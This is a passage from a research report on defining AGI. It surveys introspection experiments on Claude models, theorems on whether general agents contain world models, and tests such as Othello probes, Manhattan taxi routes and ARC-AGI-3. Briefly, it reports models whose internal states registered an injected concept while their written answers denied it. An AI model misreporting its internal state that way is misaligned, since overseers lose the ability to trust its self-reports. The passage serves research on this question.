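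These results don't show how models compare with people. Ackerman didn't give the games to people. Liu and colleagues mention studies in which commercial models judged their own answers better than people did, for instance when predicting American football results, but these studies tend to use fewer than 50 examples. Weak students often overestimate how well they will do, so a system could be poorly calibrated and still be above the human median.

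### Planting a thought and asking about it

Good behaviour in a game doesn't reveal whether a model's statements about itself reflect what is happening inside it. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this on Anthropic's Claude models by changing their internal activity and asking whether they noticed. The method works in four steps:

1. Record the model's activations (the numbers passing through its network) as it prepares to respond to "Tell me about" followed by a word, such as "dust".
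2. Subtract its average activations for other words. What is left is a pattern that represents dust.
3. Tell the model that researchers may inject thoughts into its network, and add the pattern to its activations in some trials but not others.
4. Ask whether it detects an injected thought, and what the thought is about.

A trial counted as a success only if the model's answer was coherent, named the right concept, and reported the injection before mentioning the word. The order matters because a model that has just written "dust" for no reason could infer from its own text that something was wrong. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models, succeeded about 20% of the time with the best settings. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. If its successes are treated as yes-or-no judgements, these rates give an AUROC of 0.6.

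In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed". When Lindsey left out the explanation about injected thoughts and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, its answers suggested awareness of the injection in only 2 of 50 trials.

In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's side of a conversation and asked the model about it. The model usually called the word an accident. When Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the activations just before that point, the model accepted the word as its own. The model evidently uses some trace of its earlier activity to judge whether it meant to say a word. This test is closer to ordinary use than planting a thought, and the ability could help a system notice when somebody has tampered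 with its output.

Lindsey sets four requirements for genuine introspection. A model's description of its internal state must be accurate, and it must depend on that state. The state's influence on the description must not pass through the model's own written output, and the model must represent the state internally as its own before describing it. The experiments give good evidence that some trials meet the first three requirements, but only indirect evidence for the fourth.

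Later work has made the effect look both more robust and less impressive. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that other researchers have reproduced it in open models. With a little extra training, one group raised detection to as much as 95.5% with no false alarms, and the trained models named 71.2% of concepts that were not in the training. A model that scores low on the original test can therefore have the ability without showing it. *Latent Introspection* (2026) supports this with open models whose internal probabilities reflected an injection even when the models denied it in their written answers.

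The same paper also cites evidence that models can't reliably tell an injection from a matching change to the text they were given. On that reading, they notice that something is odd without recognizing that it is in their own processing. That ability is still useful, but detecting planted concepts, even at 95.5%, gives an employer very little evidence about whether the model knows when its invoices are wrong. The betting games are the better starting point for grading AGI because they measure a decision that people need a system to make.

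The models Ackerman and Lindsey tested are now more than a year old. Newer models tended to do better in the Delegate Game, and the two newest did best in Lindsey's tests, so current models may well do better still.

### Whether general intelligence requires it

Johnson and colleagues argue that the main thing AI lacks is wisdom, by which they mean the ability to handle problems that no calculation can settle. People have many rules for such problems, but the rules conflict. A leading heart specialist has good reason to trust her own judgement, but also to defer to a junior colleague who knows the patient's history better. People need metacognition to choose between the rules, and to notice when a fact is missing or a trusted rule has started to give absurd results.

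The paper concludes that better metacognition would make AI more reliable in new situations, easier to understand, more cooperative and safer, but it does not claim that AGI is impossible without metacognition. Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote the paper, also co-wrote the AGI definition that has no separate score for metacognition.

Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, come closer to calling metacognition necessary. They argue that a general system will meet situations unlike anything in its training. It then has to recognise that the situation is unfamiliar, work out which of its abilities apply, check whether its approach is succeeding, and change course if it isn't. These are all metacognitive tasks, and the researchers suggest that weakness at them may explain why language models fail so abruptly on unusual problems.

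Most of their report is about consciousness. Several theories treat metacognition, world models and the integration of information as signs of consciousness, and the researchers point out that the same features would help make a system generally intelligent. They speculate that awareness may be how animals monitor and control their own thinking. If so, a definition of AGI that required metacognition might implicitly require consciousness, which Morris and colleagues deliberately left out of their definition.

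An evaluator can test whether a system knows when to ask for help without taking a view on whether it is conscious. The researchers who link intelligence to consciousness say the two are independent in principle, and they call this part of their report its most speculative. Their evidence from animals is partly circular, because people tend to judge an animal conscious when it behaves intelligently. One of their illustrative calculations, which uses made-up readings, gives a fly a 91% probability of being conscious while assuming it has no metacognition.

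The argument from unfamiliar situations is a good one, and it doesn't depend on consciousness. It shows that something has to notice the errors, but it need not be the model. A programming agent can run its code and see whether the tests pass. A second model can review the first one's work, and a person can review both. In one experiment that Liu and colleagues describe, researchers trained a small separate program, called a probe, to read a model's internal signals, and the probe used them to make better decisions about when to use tools.

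Johnson and colleagues would still count much of this as metacognition. Their suggestions for engineering it include separate "auditor" modules and debates between independent systems. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system, including its harness, so their approach would count it too. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what counts as part of the system. A capability-based definition can require the whole system to recognise its errors, but it provides no grounds for requiring a single neural network to do so alone.

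Self-knowledge is still useful when outside checks are available, because checking costs money. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of the errors in the answers it examines. Examining all 100 of system B's answers would catch 36 of its 40 errors. Examining only the 40 answers that B marks as uncertain would catch about 31 of them, for 40% of the cost. System A can't indicate which answers to check, so examining 40 of its answers would catch about 14 errors.

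Checks are also weakest on unfamiliar problems, where the argument for metacognition is strongest. Tests exist for familiar kinds of program, but far fewer exist for an unusual legal question or a new scientific idea. A second model trained on much the same text may share the first one's blind spots. A human expert may do better, but someone has to decide when to call the expert. If a person has to watch the system constantly to see when it needs help, it isn't working autonomously. A system that Morris and colleagues would trust as an agent has to recognise for itself when it needs help, whether the warning comes from the model or from another part of the package.

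## Deciding whether general intelligence requires a world model

A system that is deciding whether to ask for help has to predict what will happen if it carries on alone. Many researchers think general intelligence depends on predictions like this, and some level schemes mention world models for that reason. Wang and Sun, for example, require them of robots at their fourth level. But the claim that a general system needs a world model can mean three different things:

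- Information. The system must contain enough information to predict how its environment will respond to its actions.
- Planning. The system must use that information to compare possible actions before choosing one.
- Design. Its developers must give it a separate component that makes the predictions.

The claim that general intelligence requires a world model can mean that a system needs information about the world, that it needs to plan with that information, or that it needs a separate component to store it. A taxi driver who takes the right turnings out of habit has information about the city, a driver who compares two routes before setting off is planning with it, and a car with a navigation system keeps its map in a separate component. The best evidence so far concerns only the need for information, and doesn't show that a general system also needs to plan or to have a separate component.

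### Early arguments on both sides

In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that intelligence doesn't need a model of the world. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) summarises his argument that the world is its own best model and that all intelligent behaviour can come from a loop of sensing and acting. For example, a robot that has to find a cup can look at the table instead of consulting a stored map, which may be out of date.

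Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, note that researchers have built many artificial creatures that do their tasks apparently without an internal model. In one classic design, each light sensor on a small vehicle drives the wheel on the opposite side, so the vehicle steers towards a lamp without storing anything about it. Brooks's approach is weaker when a task depends on the future, because a robot can look at a table to see where a cup is now, but not whether the cup would survive a fall.

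Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby had reached the opposite conclusion in 1970. They titled their paper "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator is anything that keeps a system within bounds, as a thermostat does with a room. The paper was influential, but Virgo and colleagues point out that its proof covers only regulators that aren't unnecessarily complex. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) reports another criticism, that Conant and Ashby defined "model" and "good" too loosely.

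According to Richens and colleagues, Conant and Ashby's proof shows only that, under several strong assumptions, an agent that makes its environment as predictable as possible must always take the same action in the same state. Conant and Ashby treat this set of responses as the model, even if the response is the same in every state. If leaving a heater on all winter happened to keep a greenhouse at the right temperature, the heater would count as a model of the greenhouse.

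Virgo and colleagues offer a replacement theorem that needs few assumptions. Whenever an agent succeeds at regulating something, an observer can interpret the agent as having beliefs about its environment and updating them as its sensor readings change. The theorem covers the light-seeking vehicle only because the beliefs may be trivial. They also depend partly on the observer, so two observers may attribute different beliefs to the same machine. A thermostat has a model in this sense, so the theorem doesn't help distinguish a general system from a very simple one.

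### How choices reveal what an agent knows

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind prove that if an agent is good enough at a wide range of multi-step goals, anyone who can watch its choices can work out approximately how its environment behaves. That information must therefore be somewhere in the agent.

The environment in the proof is a controlled Markov process. It has a finite set of states, a set of actions, and a probability for each result of each action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. In a warehouse, one state might be "the robot is at the closed door" and one action might be "push", which opens the door with probability 0.3. In this setting, a world model is any approximation of all these probabilities with limited error.

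A simple goal is to be in a certain state now, at the next step or eventually. Simple goals can form a sequence, and the number of goals in the sequence is its depth, n. A goal can also offer alternatives, as in one of the paper's examples, where a maintenance robot can either carry out a series of repairs or find an engineer and report the fault.

The agent may fall short of the best possible agent by at most a fraction δ (delta), called its failure rate. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, this agent must achieve it at least 72% of the time. The proof assumes nothing about how the agent works or how its developers trained it.

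The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose the warehouse has a red button and a blue button that do nothing, and the robot gets this either-or goal:

- press red, then push the door 10 times and have it open at most k times; or
- press blue, then push the door 10 times and have it open more than k times.

The robot can't influence how often the door opens, so its only real decision is which button to press. With P = 0.3, the chances are:

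| k | At most k openings | More than k openings | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 97% | Blue |
| 1 | 15% | 85% | Blue |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | Blue |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | Red |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | Red |

The best possible agent switches from blue to red at k = 3. An observer who knows only which buttons it pressed can infer that the door opens about 3 times in 10. An agent with a δ of 0.1 has to switch at the same point, because the worse button's chance of success is always less than 90% of the better one's. An agent with a δ of 0.5 could switch anywhere from k = 2 to k = 4, so the observer could infer only that P is roughly between 0.2 and 0.4.

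The observer can reconstruct the whole environment by repeating this for every state, action and result. For each probability, the proof uses only a small set of either-or goals like these, so the agent need not be good at every conceivable goal.

### Working the error bound

The paper's first theorem limits the error in each reconstructed probability:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

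- P is the true probability and P̂ is the estimate from the agent's choices.
- n is the greatest depth of goal at which the agent is competent. Ten pushes make a goal of depth 21: one for the button, and two for each push (reaching the door and pushing it, then getting the required result).
- δ is the failure rate.

For P = 0.5, n = 51 and δ = 0.1, the bound is √(0.5 ÷ (50 × 0.9)), or about 0.105, so the observer might estimate a probability of 0.5 as anything from about 0.4 to 0.6.

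| P | δ | n | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 51 | 0.105 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 201 | 0.053 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 451 | 0.105 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 51 | 0.021 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 881 | 0.005 |

Making the goals about four times as deep halves the error. Depth can also make up for poor performance. An agent with a δ of 0.9 may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent. But if it does so on goals of depth 451, its choices reveal as much as those of the much better agent at depth 51.

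The theorem is weak on rare events because its error bound can exceed their probability. For an event with a probability of 0.01, the bound at depth 51 is 0.021, so an agent could treat the event as impossible and still meet the theorem's conditions. A goal of depth 51 includes only 25 attempts, and there is a 78% chance that the event never happens in that many. To guarantee an error of no more than half the probability, the agent would have to be competent at goals of depth 881. This limitation hardly matters for a sticky door, but it matters a great deal for a system that runs a chemical plant, where people most need the system to understand the rare events.

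### When an agent can do without

The second theorem in *General agents contain world models* concerns agents that look only one step ahead. Even if such an agent is perfect at every goal it can reach with its next action, its choices set no limits on the probability that an action will have a given outcome. The agent only has to know which action is best. If pushing a door works more often than pulling it, the agent pushes, whether the chances are 2% and 1% or 90% and 80%. A perfect score on a test of only one-step decisions therefore can't guarantee that a system has a world model.

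An agent with one goal doesn't need to know much about its environment either. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) shows that the best policy for a single reward contains n log m bits of information about the environment, where n is now the number of states and m the number of actions. With 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits, which is very little compared with the 1,900 separate probabilities needed to describe the same environment fully. An agent needs a detailed world model when it has many goals that take many steps, which is roughly what people mean by "general".

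### Recovering a model in practice

Richens and colleagues tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action had at most five possible results. They trained ten agents on each of 11 amounts of experience, from 500 to 10,000 random steps, and then gave them either-or goals of different depths. The average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.171, for the least experienced agents and the shallowest goals, to 0.031, for the most experienced agents and deep goals. Experience made a larger difference than goal depth, as deeper goals reduced the error only to 0.155 for agents trained on 500 steps.

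Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's condition on δ. The method still recovered fairly accurate models from agents that did well on average.

There are two reasons to be cautious about these results. The paper describes the error as an average over all combinations of state, action and result. If this is literally correct, 0.031 is less impressive, because the 20 probabilities for each action add up to 1, so guessing zero every time would give an average error of only 0.05. More importantly, the agents already had explicit world models. Each estimated the probabilities from its training and used them to plan. The experiment shows that an observer can recover a model from choices alone, but it doesn't test whether an agent without a built-in model would acquire one.

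### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that every state is reachable from every other, and that the probabilities of moving between states never change. It also assumes that the agent sees the complete state of the environment and never chooses at random. A real office violates most of these conditions because people withhold information, suppliers change their prices, and sent emails can't be taken back.

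Even where the assumptions hold, the result is only about the information in the agent's policy. Richens and colleagues say they prove that this information includes a world model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. Suppose, for example, that an engineer calculated the best first action for every goal in the warehouse and stored the answers in a table. An observer could recover the door's probabilities by looking up the same bets in the table, so it contains a world model in the theorem's sense. But the table never plans, and it has no separate component for prediction.

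Later work has relaxed several of the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that sometimes choose at random, provided that δ is below 0.5. This limit excludes agents that pick a button by tossing a coin. Such an agent achieves each of the either-or goals half the time, which is always at least half as good as the best possible agent, yet nothing can be learned from its choices. Allowing random choices also weakens the guarantee. For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and depth 51, the bound rises from 0.105 to about 0.19.

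Cifuentes also extends the proof to agents that can't see the whole state. Even an agent that sees nothing can achieve the goals as often as possible by choosing the right button and then moving at random, because there is no time limit and random wandering will eventually bring it to the door often enough. The only thing it needs to know about the environment is the probability that determines the first choice. Full observation is a special case of partial observation, so the same strategy would work for the goals in the original proof, and an agent could pass all of these tests without planning a route.

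The blind agent can also achieve a goal without knowing it has done so, because the goals refer to the true state of the environment, not to what the agent observes. Cifuentes notes that if the goals referred to observations instead, a blind agent could perform perfectly without knowing anything about the world behind them. A penalty for slowness might also make the result false, because wandering at random would no longer be the best strategy. This is a serious limitation, since nearly all useful work has a deadline.

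*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) drops the condition that an agent do reasonably well at every goal and requires only that it do well on average. This fits the DeepMind experiment better, since those agents did well on average but failed at some goals. More generally, Nayebi concludes that the tasks determine what an agent has to know, and that no test can force it to make a distinction the tasks never use.

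One of Nayebi's results explains why the either-or goals need so many values of k. An agent that only bets on whether a delivery will arrive on time will make the same bet when the chance is 60% as when it is 90%. To find out which it believes, an observer can offer it a choice between betting on the delivery and entering lotteries with different known chances of winning. The chance of winning at which it starts to prefer the lottery reveals its estimate.

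Another result is that an agent can do well on some tasks only if it remembers past differences that affect which choice is right. Suppose the forgetful office system from earlier in this report has to choose between two codes for an invoice. Code A is right 90% of the time if a colleague corrected the system the day before, and code B is right 90% of the time if not. The two cases are equally common and look the same on the screen. A system that remembers whether it was corrected is right 90% of the time, while one that forgets is right 50% of the time whatever it chooses.

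### What an agent can still lack

An agent that does well on such tests has to know approximately what its actions will lead to, but Nayebi shows that it needn't know what would have happened if it had acted differently. For example, if half of patients recover with a medicine and half recover without it, the medicine may do nothing for anyone, or it may cure everyone who would have stayed ill and prevent the recovery of everyone who would have recovered without it. The probabilities of recovery with and without the medicine are the same in both cases, so an agent could choose treatments perfectly well without knowing whether the medicine helped a particular patient.

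Richens and colleagues also point out that coping with new goals in a familiar environment takes less knowledge than coping with a changed environment. Suppose that flicking a switch leaves a lamp on and a room warm. An agent that knows this can achieve any goal involving the lamp, the room or both, without knowing whether the lamp heats the room. It needs to know that if somebody replaces the bulb with one that gives off no heat. A definition of AGI that includes adapting to new workplaces therefore requires more than the theorem can guarantee.

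### The case for building one in

Richens and colleagues argue that their result removes one of the main reasons for avoiding explicit world models. If a general agent has to learn how its environment works anyway, developers may as well tackle that problem directly. They give LeCun's 2022 proposal, "A path towards autonomous machine intelligence", as an example of an explicitly model-based design.

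In LeCun's architecture, a perception module estimates the current state of the world. A world model predicts how that state would change under a proposed series of actions, a cost module scores the predicted results, and an actor searches for the series with the lowest cost. The world model predicts abstract features instead of every pixel, so it can ignore unpredictable details such as the movement of leaves in the wind. LeCun is therefore asking for predictive information, planning, and a separate component for the world model.

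*A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) gives two practical arguments for explicit world models. The first is that they can be reused across tasks. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards, and it has to start again for each new task. A robot that has learned to stack boxes would have to learn to load a van from scratch, even though the boxes weigh the same and fall the same way. A separate world model keeps the knowledge of how boxes behave, so only the goal has to change.

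The second is safety and cost. A car that can simulate a skid doesn't have to crash to learn that braking hard on ice is a mistake. According to Oh, a typical explicit model has four parts. An encoder compresses what the sensors detect into a short description. A memory keeps track of things no longer visible. A dynamics model predicts the next description, and a decoder can turn it back into an image or another observation. Feeding each prediction back into the model produces an imagined sequence of events, called a rollout.

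A component labelled "world model" does not guarantee good planning, because errors build up over a rollout. If each predicted step has an independent 99% chance of being right, a 50-step rollout has a 61% chance of containing no mistakes.

*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) proves that a system that chooses by consulting a world model can never beat the best decision its inputs already support, however long it simulates, because the model's output depends only on what went into it. If nothing in a robot's inputs indicates that a bridge has collapsed, simulating the journey again won't reveal the collapse, but a phone call could. The theorem compares ways of deciding from the same information, not networks of the same size, so an explicit model could still help a limited system use its information better.

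### The case for letting one emerge

The reply is that large models may acquire much of this knowledge without a special component. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, points out that predicting actions and predicting their results are closely related tasks, and that a language model gets practice at both from ordinary text:

- "To get the cat off the table, she…" calls for an action, which is what a policy provides.
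- "She clapped her hands, and the cat…" calls for a result, which is what a world model provides.
- "The cat fled because she…" calls for the action that explains a result.

A model can learn all three by predicting the next word, because its training text describes an enormous number of events and their consequences. Zhu suggests that later training through interaction can strengthen what it learns. Richens and colleagues cite growing evidence that agents without an explicit model learn implicit ones, and that some plan, although this is difficult to test in real systems.

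Text is likely to leave gaps in a model's knowledge of the world, because people rarely write down things like how hard to grip an egg. A model can also learn how a story usually continues without learning what would really happen. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) takes a middle position, using language models as partial world models and accounting for the limits of treating them as full ones. It relies on affordances, the actions that a situation makes possible, such as pulling a handle or sitting on a chair. A partial model may be enough for a given task. For example, a system that books flights needs to predict cancellations but not turbulence.

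The theorem applies to every sufficiently capable agent regardless of its design, so it can't settle whether developers should build a world model explicitly. Supporters of explicit models can argue that developers will need a world model anyway and should build a good one, while supporters of language models can argue that a capable system will acquire one anyway, so developers needn't build one. The two sides really disagree about which approach reaches a given ability with less data, less computation and less damage to robots. The answer may well differ between a warehouse and an office, because text about office work is plentiful and mistakes there are usually easier to undo.

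### Whether a definition should mention world models

One way to define general intelligence is to list what a system must have inside it. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) proposes 23 constraints drawn from AI research, anthropology, law and economics. Each constraint has to be necessary for any general intelligence, distinct from the others, and supported by at least two independent lines of evidence. Building a world model was one of the 30 original candidates, but Bakshi merged it with limits on attention, arguing that both concern how a system divides limited resources over a representation of the world.

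The merger is hard to defend because a system could predict the effects of its actions very well and still attend to the wrong things, or focus well and predict badly. The merged constraint describes what AI lacks as a selective filter over a persistent world model, which assumes the world model instead of asking whether a system needs one. Bakshi also accepts that humans are the only example of general intelligence available for study, which makes it much easier to show that people have a certain feature than that general intelligence requires it.

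Bakshi keeps causal reasoning as a separate constraint. Nayebi's results imply that, in a fully observed environment, an agent can't do well at a broad enough set of multi-step goals without knowing approximately what its actions cause. A capability-based definition that included such goals would therefore test for this knowledge indirectly. But an agent can choose well without being able to reason about what would have happened otherwise. Bakshi's example of such reasoning is a court deciding whether an injury would have occurred but for the defendant's action. Evaluators who want AGI to include this ability have to add tasks that require it.

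Bakshi calls lists of constraints and lists of capabilities complementary, which is fair if the purpose is to guide research. But a separate requirement for a world model would add little to a capability-based definition like Morris and colleagues'. It would be redundant if the tasks can't be done without a world model, and otherwise it would disqualify a system for how it works rather than for what it can do. Evaluators could also disagree about what counts as a world model. Zhu notes that people apply the term to video generators, simulators and even ordinary policies, so one evaluator could pass nearly every system while another accepted only LeCun's kind of architecture.

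A capability-based definition can therefore leave out world models, as long as its tests include tasks that are hard to do without one. Short, separate questions won't be enough. Organising a conference over six months would be better, especially if the venue might cancel and the goal might change from a large public event to a small private one. Evaluators should also move the system to an unfamiliar workplace, where old habits give the wrong results, and set deadlines so that it can't succeed by trying actions at random. They would have to trigger rare problems deliberately, because a problem that occurs one time in a hundred may never appear in a test of ordinary length.

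There can still be good reasons to require an explicit world model in a particular product. Before a chemical plant's control system opens a valve, a regulator might want the operator to show what the system predicts will happen, which is much easier if a separate component makes the predictions. That would be a safety rule for the plant, and it would apply whether or not the system counted as AGI.

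## Testing whether a system has a world model

A definition of AGI can leave out world models, but people who depend on a system still want to know whether it has one. A warehouse manager, for example, would want to know in advance whether a robot can predict what happens when it pulls out the bottom box. The theorem by Richens and colleagues can't answer this for a real robot, because nobody can confirm that the robot meets the theorem's conditions. Researchers instead test for a world model by reading a system's internal state, checking whether its behaviour is consistent with a single world, or measuring how quickly it learns in an unfamiliar environment.

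### Reading internal states

The best-known early experiment used Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board and flipping each other's discs. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a GPT-style model on lists of the squares players chose, without giving it the board or the rules. The model learned to produce legal moves with high accuracy. The researchers then trained probes that could identify what was on each square from the model's internal activity, so that activity contained information about the board.

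A probe can find information that a model never uses. Li and colleagues therefore also edited the model's internal representation of the board, and in at least some situations the model's moves changed to suit the edited position. This kind of causal check is much stronger evidence of a world model than a probe alone.

A failed probe is harder to interpret, because the model may encode the information in a different form from the one the probe was trained to detect. Li and colleagues had found that linear probes, which add up weighted signals, did worse than more complicated ones. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, explained why. The model recorded discs as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move, rather than as black or white. The code for a black disc therefore switches every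 turn, so a linear probe trained to detect black does poorly. Linear probes trained to detect "mine" and "yours" worked, and the researchers could control the model's moves with simple arithmetic on its activity.

### Checking behaviour for consistency

People outside a company usually can't inspect its models this way, but they can watch what the models do. A system can do well on one obvious test, whether its moves in a game are legal, without having a world model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a version of Connect 4 that has seven columns and 1,000 rows, and continues until the grid is full. A program that picks columns at random, without looking at the grid, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

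Vafa and colleagues propose two stricter tests, called compression and distinction. To pass the compression test, a model should accept the same continuations after any two routes that lead to the same place. To pass the distinction test, it should identify which continuations are legal after one route but not the other when the routes lead to different places.

They applied these tests to models trained on taxi journeys in Manhattan. They represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, and each journey as an origin, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" or "south-east". One model learned from shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest under slightly altered distances, and a third from random wandering. They also forced detours by replacing some of each model's turns with other legal turns chosen at random.

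| Training journeys | Next turn legal | Compression score | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 10% of turns replaced | Valid routes, 75% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | about 100% | 10% | 99% | 8% | 0% |
| Altered shortest routes | about 100% | 5% | 96% | 3% | 0% |
| Random wandering | about 100% | 50% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest path for 97% of new journeys, but replacing just 1% of its turns reduced the share of valid routes from 99% to 69%. The model trained on random routes was affected much less, probably because its training data included far more ways of getting from one place to another.

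Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map implied by the third model's journeys. It had streets pointing in impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. To check whether a few errors could have caused this, they added random errors to correct journeys at the same rate as the model made them. The map drawn from those journeys looked much more like Manhattan.

The tests also distinguished between two Othello models that had looked equally good in earlier evaluations, one trained on championship games and the other on artificially generated games. Only the model trained on generated games consistently treated different openings that led to the same board as equivalent, and only that model kept playing legally after forced detours.

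General-purpose language models had similar problems with puzzles about seating three people. Putting Ann in seat 1 and Ben in seat 2 gives the same arrangement as putting Ben in seat 2 and Cat in seat 3, so a consistent solver should accept and reject the same statements in both cases. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored only 21% on compression, which measures this consistency. That result is from 2024 and is weak evidence about current models.

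### Looking inside the taxi model

In *World Modeling in Transformers* (September 2026), Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas used a probe to examine the internal activity of the model trained on random wandering, and found an accurate map. They could identify 99.6% of intersections from this activity with at least 90% accuracy. They could also predict, with 89.2% accuracy, where a legal turn would lead for intersections held back from the probe's training.

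The researchers "teleported" the taxi to confirm that the model used this map. They chose cases in which the taxi was one turn from its destination, then changed the model's internal signal for the taxi's position to that of another intersection, from which the destination lay in a different direction. The model chose the correct turn for the new position in 93% of 200 cases. It never chose that turn without the edit, and chose it only 8% of the time when the researchers inserted the signal for a random intersection.

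The model made mistakes partly because its signal for the taxi's true position weakened when the taxi was on a long journey and still far from its destination. The model stores the signals for more than 4,500 intersections in a small space, so many of them overlap, and the signal for another intersection could become stronger than the true one. If both intersections allowed the same turns, the next move was still legal and the model often recovered. If not, it might route the taxi through a building. Long journeys were rare in training, where the destination was typically nine moves from the start, compared with 32 in the test that produced the strange map.

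A model can fail the compression test even when it has tracked its location correctly. In 94 of the 146 pairs of routes that Beckmann and colleagues examined, the model failed although its internal signals placed both routes at the same, correct intersection. In those cases, the errors arose after the routes met.

Strengthening the correct position signal throughout each journey raised the share of fully legal journeys from 91.5% to 97.3%, eliminating about two thirds of the failures. The compression score rose only from 52% to 69%, and success on a difficult detour test only from 63% to 72%. Either the model has other weaknesses or the repair was imperfect.

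The earlier conclusion is better supported for the other two models. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7% of intersections in the model trained on shortest routes, and 17.1% in the one trained on altered routes. Both models had an internal "compass" that pointed towards the destination, which helps explain how they gave such good directions despite their poor maps.

A more accurate internal map doesn't guarantee much better navigation either. Beckmann and colleagues compared two smaller models trained on random wandering, one of which also learned to predict its own next internal state. With that extra training, the share of streets the researchers could recover from the model rose from 81.9% to 94.8%, but success on the detour test rose only from 77.5% to 78.5%.

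### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

In the 1600s Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict where a planet would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applied to falling apples and tides. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model trained to predict orbits would learn Newton's law of gravity.

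Researchers trained a model on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet and searched for a formula that matched its answers. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The researchers got a different formula for each of five groups of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19 × *m*₁)), where *m*₁ is a mass, and three of the five didn't include distance at all. The same procedure recovered Newton's law every time from a comparison model that was given the planets' true masses, positions and velocities.

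This test is based on the idea that how a system learns a new task from a few examples reveals its assumptions. Vafa and colleagues also tried it on Othello. They gave each board position an arbitrary label of 0 or 1, taught a model some of the labels, and checked whether it gave the same label to different sequences of moves that led to the same position. A transformer (the type of network behind most language models) that had already learned Othello was no more consistent than an untrained one, scoring 0.70 compared with 0.71.

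When the researchers trained another Othello model to reconstruct boards, it often produced a wrong board that had the same legal moves as the correct one. They concluded that such models tend to group together boards that have the same legal moves. Beckmann and colleagues found the same kind of grouping in the taxi model, which also had an accurate map, so grouping doesn't by itself show that a model lacks a world model.

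Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that the design of the orbit model was largely to blame. It divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate bins and started out with no information about which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead, and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. They then varied how many past positions the model could see. Two are enough to apply Newton's laws, because

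next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

and the acceleration depends only on where the planet is relative to the sun. The researchers measured how well a linear probe could recover different quantities from the model's activity, where 1 is perfect.

| Positions the model can see | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
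| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The model with access to 100 positions therefore worked more like Kepler, and the one with access to two worked more like Newton. The Kepler-like model predicted positions more accurately, because fitting a curve to many points reduces the effect of noise. So choosing between them on accuracy alone would favor the model that represented gravity less well.

This only partly answers Vafa and colleagues, because Liu and colleagues used simpler data and relied on probes, without checking whether the model used the force or could apply it to a new task. A model that fits ellipses arguably does have a limited world model, since an ellipse is a true and compact description of an undisturbed orbit. That description is enough for an almanac, but a space agency needs more, because a spacecraft that fires its engine leaves its old ellipse, and its earlier positions then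 become misleading.

### Learning an unfamiliar game

All these tests require researchers to know the true state of the world, such as the board or the street map. ARC-AGI-3 instead tests whether a system can work out a new world for itself. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes 135 simple video games, 25 of which are public. The foundation, which Chollet co-founded, built them to measure how efficiently a system learns.

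A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, they can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until they act. The games avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols, so a player can't, for example, see a picture of a key and guess that it opens a door. Players get no instructions, except that AI systems get a short prompt to win, which doesn't explain how.

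One public game, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. A new player has to discover which shape they control, what the keys do, which shapes are dangerous and what completes a level. The first level is easy, and later ones combine the rules learned so far.

The score for each completed level is

(actions in the human baseline ÷ actions the system took)²

If the baseline is 30 actions, a system that takes 60 scores 25%, and one that takes 150 scores 4%. Testers stop the system at about 150 actions. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level is worth 1/15 of the total and the last is worth 5/15. A system that completes only the first three levels, taking twice as many actions as the baseline on each, therefore scores 25% × 6/15 = 10%.

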